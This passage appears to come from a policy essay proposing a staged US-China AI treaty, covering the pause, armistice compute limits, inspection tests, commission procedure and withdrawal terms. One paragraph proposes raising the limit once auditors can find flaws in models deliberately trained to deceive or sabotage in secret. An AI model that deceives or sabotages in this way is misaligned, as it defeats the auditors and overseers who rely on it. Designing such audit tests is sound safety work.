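| Adjudicator | A neutral scorekeeper | A joint commission with an outside chair | The commission on facts, the member states on penalties |
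| Pass mark | 29 of 30 staged violations found within five days | Detection and response take less than half the breakout time | Auditors find the planted flaws in 29 of 30 test models |
| If it fails | Training resumes, and the parties fix the methods and try again | The limit stays and the treaty waits | The limit stays where it is |

*The pause.* A job on 10,000 H100s performs about $10^{25}$ operations in 30 days, so a single permitted run could not be much larger than that. The pause would start within a week of the inspectors' arrival, to leave little time for a last-minute rush, and would interrupt at least one already declared run on each side. Whatever the result, the first runs afterwards would be only modestly larger than the last ones before the pause.

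Each side would stage 30 three-day violations for the other's inspectors to find. If the inspectors miss a proportion $m$ of such runs, they pass with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-m)^{30}+30\,m\,(1-m)^{29}$$

Inspectors who miss 2% of violations would pass 88% of the time. Those who miss 10% would pass 18% of the time, and those who miss 20% only about 1%. If the parties demanded a perfect score, even the inspectors who miss 2% would fail almost half the time. The inspectors would also have to clear each false alarm within three days. A neutral country would count the results but would not judge whether anyone had actually cheated.

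The pause's greatest weakness is that even a government planning to break the treaty can easily comply with the pause, so the result should be used only to evaluate the inspectors.

The *armistice* is the first stage that would slow AI much. The limit would count all the compute used to train a model and the models it was built from, so developers could not continue training today's largest models except in approved environments, such as those that make a model more honest. The armistice would continue by default, and 60 days should be enough for the other side to restart its own training.

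The commission would have five members from each side, like Korea's, and a chair from a third country to break ties. A party accused of a violation would acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, a timetable borrowed from the MIRI draft. The commission would rule on the facts within ten days, and the governments would decide how to respond. If a party missed a report, the other could withhold its own. If the commission confirmed a forbidden training run, the other party could resume training immediately.

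To pass, the parties would have to show in two consecutive terms that they could detect and respond to a violation within half the breakout time. If a dangerous model takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train and the largest plausible secret site has 20,000 H100s, they would have about ten weeks to detect and respond at first, but only 12 days a year later if progress made training six times faster. The test would get harder each term, so parties that passed narrowly would probably fail the next time without better inspections.

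The limit would halve every six months unless both sides agreed otherwise, so that a deadlocked commission couldn't leave it out of date. It would reach the MIRI draft's $10^{24}$ after about 20 months. The halving rule is the weakest point because its effect depends on how fast methods improve. After two years, the limit would be nearly twice as strict as at the start if methods improve threefold a year, but would let developers do more than twice as much if they improve sixfold.

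*The treaty.* The armistice would stay in force until the treaty replaced it, at least 13 months after the pause began even if everything went well. Assuming, as above, that $h$ is two years, a dangerous model would have a 31% chance of arriving within 13 months if nothing slowed development. Governments that thought the danger was closer could skip the separate pause and stage the violations during the first month of the armistice.

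The treaty would take effect once the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries had ratified it. If it required more countries to ratify, it might never take effect, as has so far happened with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But two countries would be too few. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years if nobody enforced a US-China agreement in other countries.

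The two notice periods reflect the concerns behind both the MIRI and Finke proposals. A member would normally give a year's notice before leaving, so that the others have time to respond. It could leave on four months' notice if the commission confirmed that an outsider was building a cluster large enough to break the limit.

The limit would rise in steps when auditors could reliably find hidden flaws in models. Developers would train some models to deceive or sabotage in secret, and auditors would have to find the flaw in 29 out of 30 such models. This test is easier to score than an expert consensus, and it measures the skill that matters. But developers can plant only the kinds of flaw they already understand, so passing would be encouraging evidence of safety, but not proof.

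A member that broke the limit would first face extra inspections, then lose access to new chips, and finally the other members would suspend their obligations towards it. These penalties might well work against a smaller country, but nobody could make the United States or China stay in the treaty, which is its weakest point. A new president could announce a withdrawal, as Trump did with the Iran agreement, and none of the earlier tests would have predicted it.
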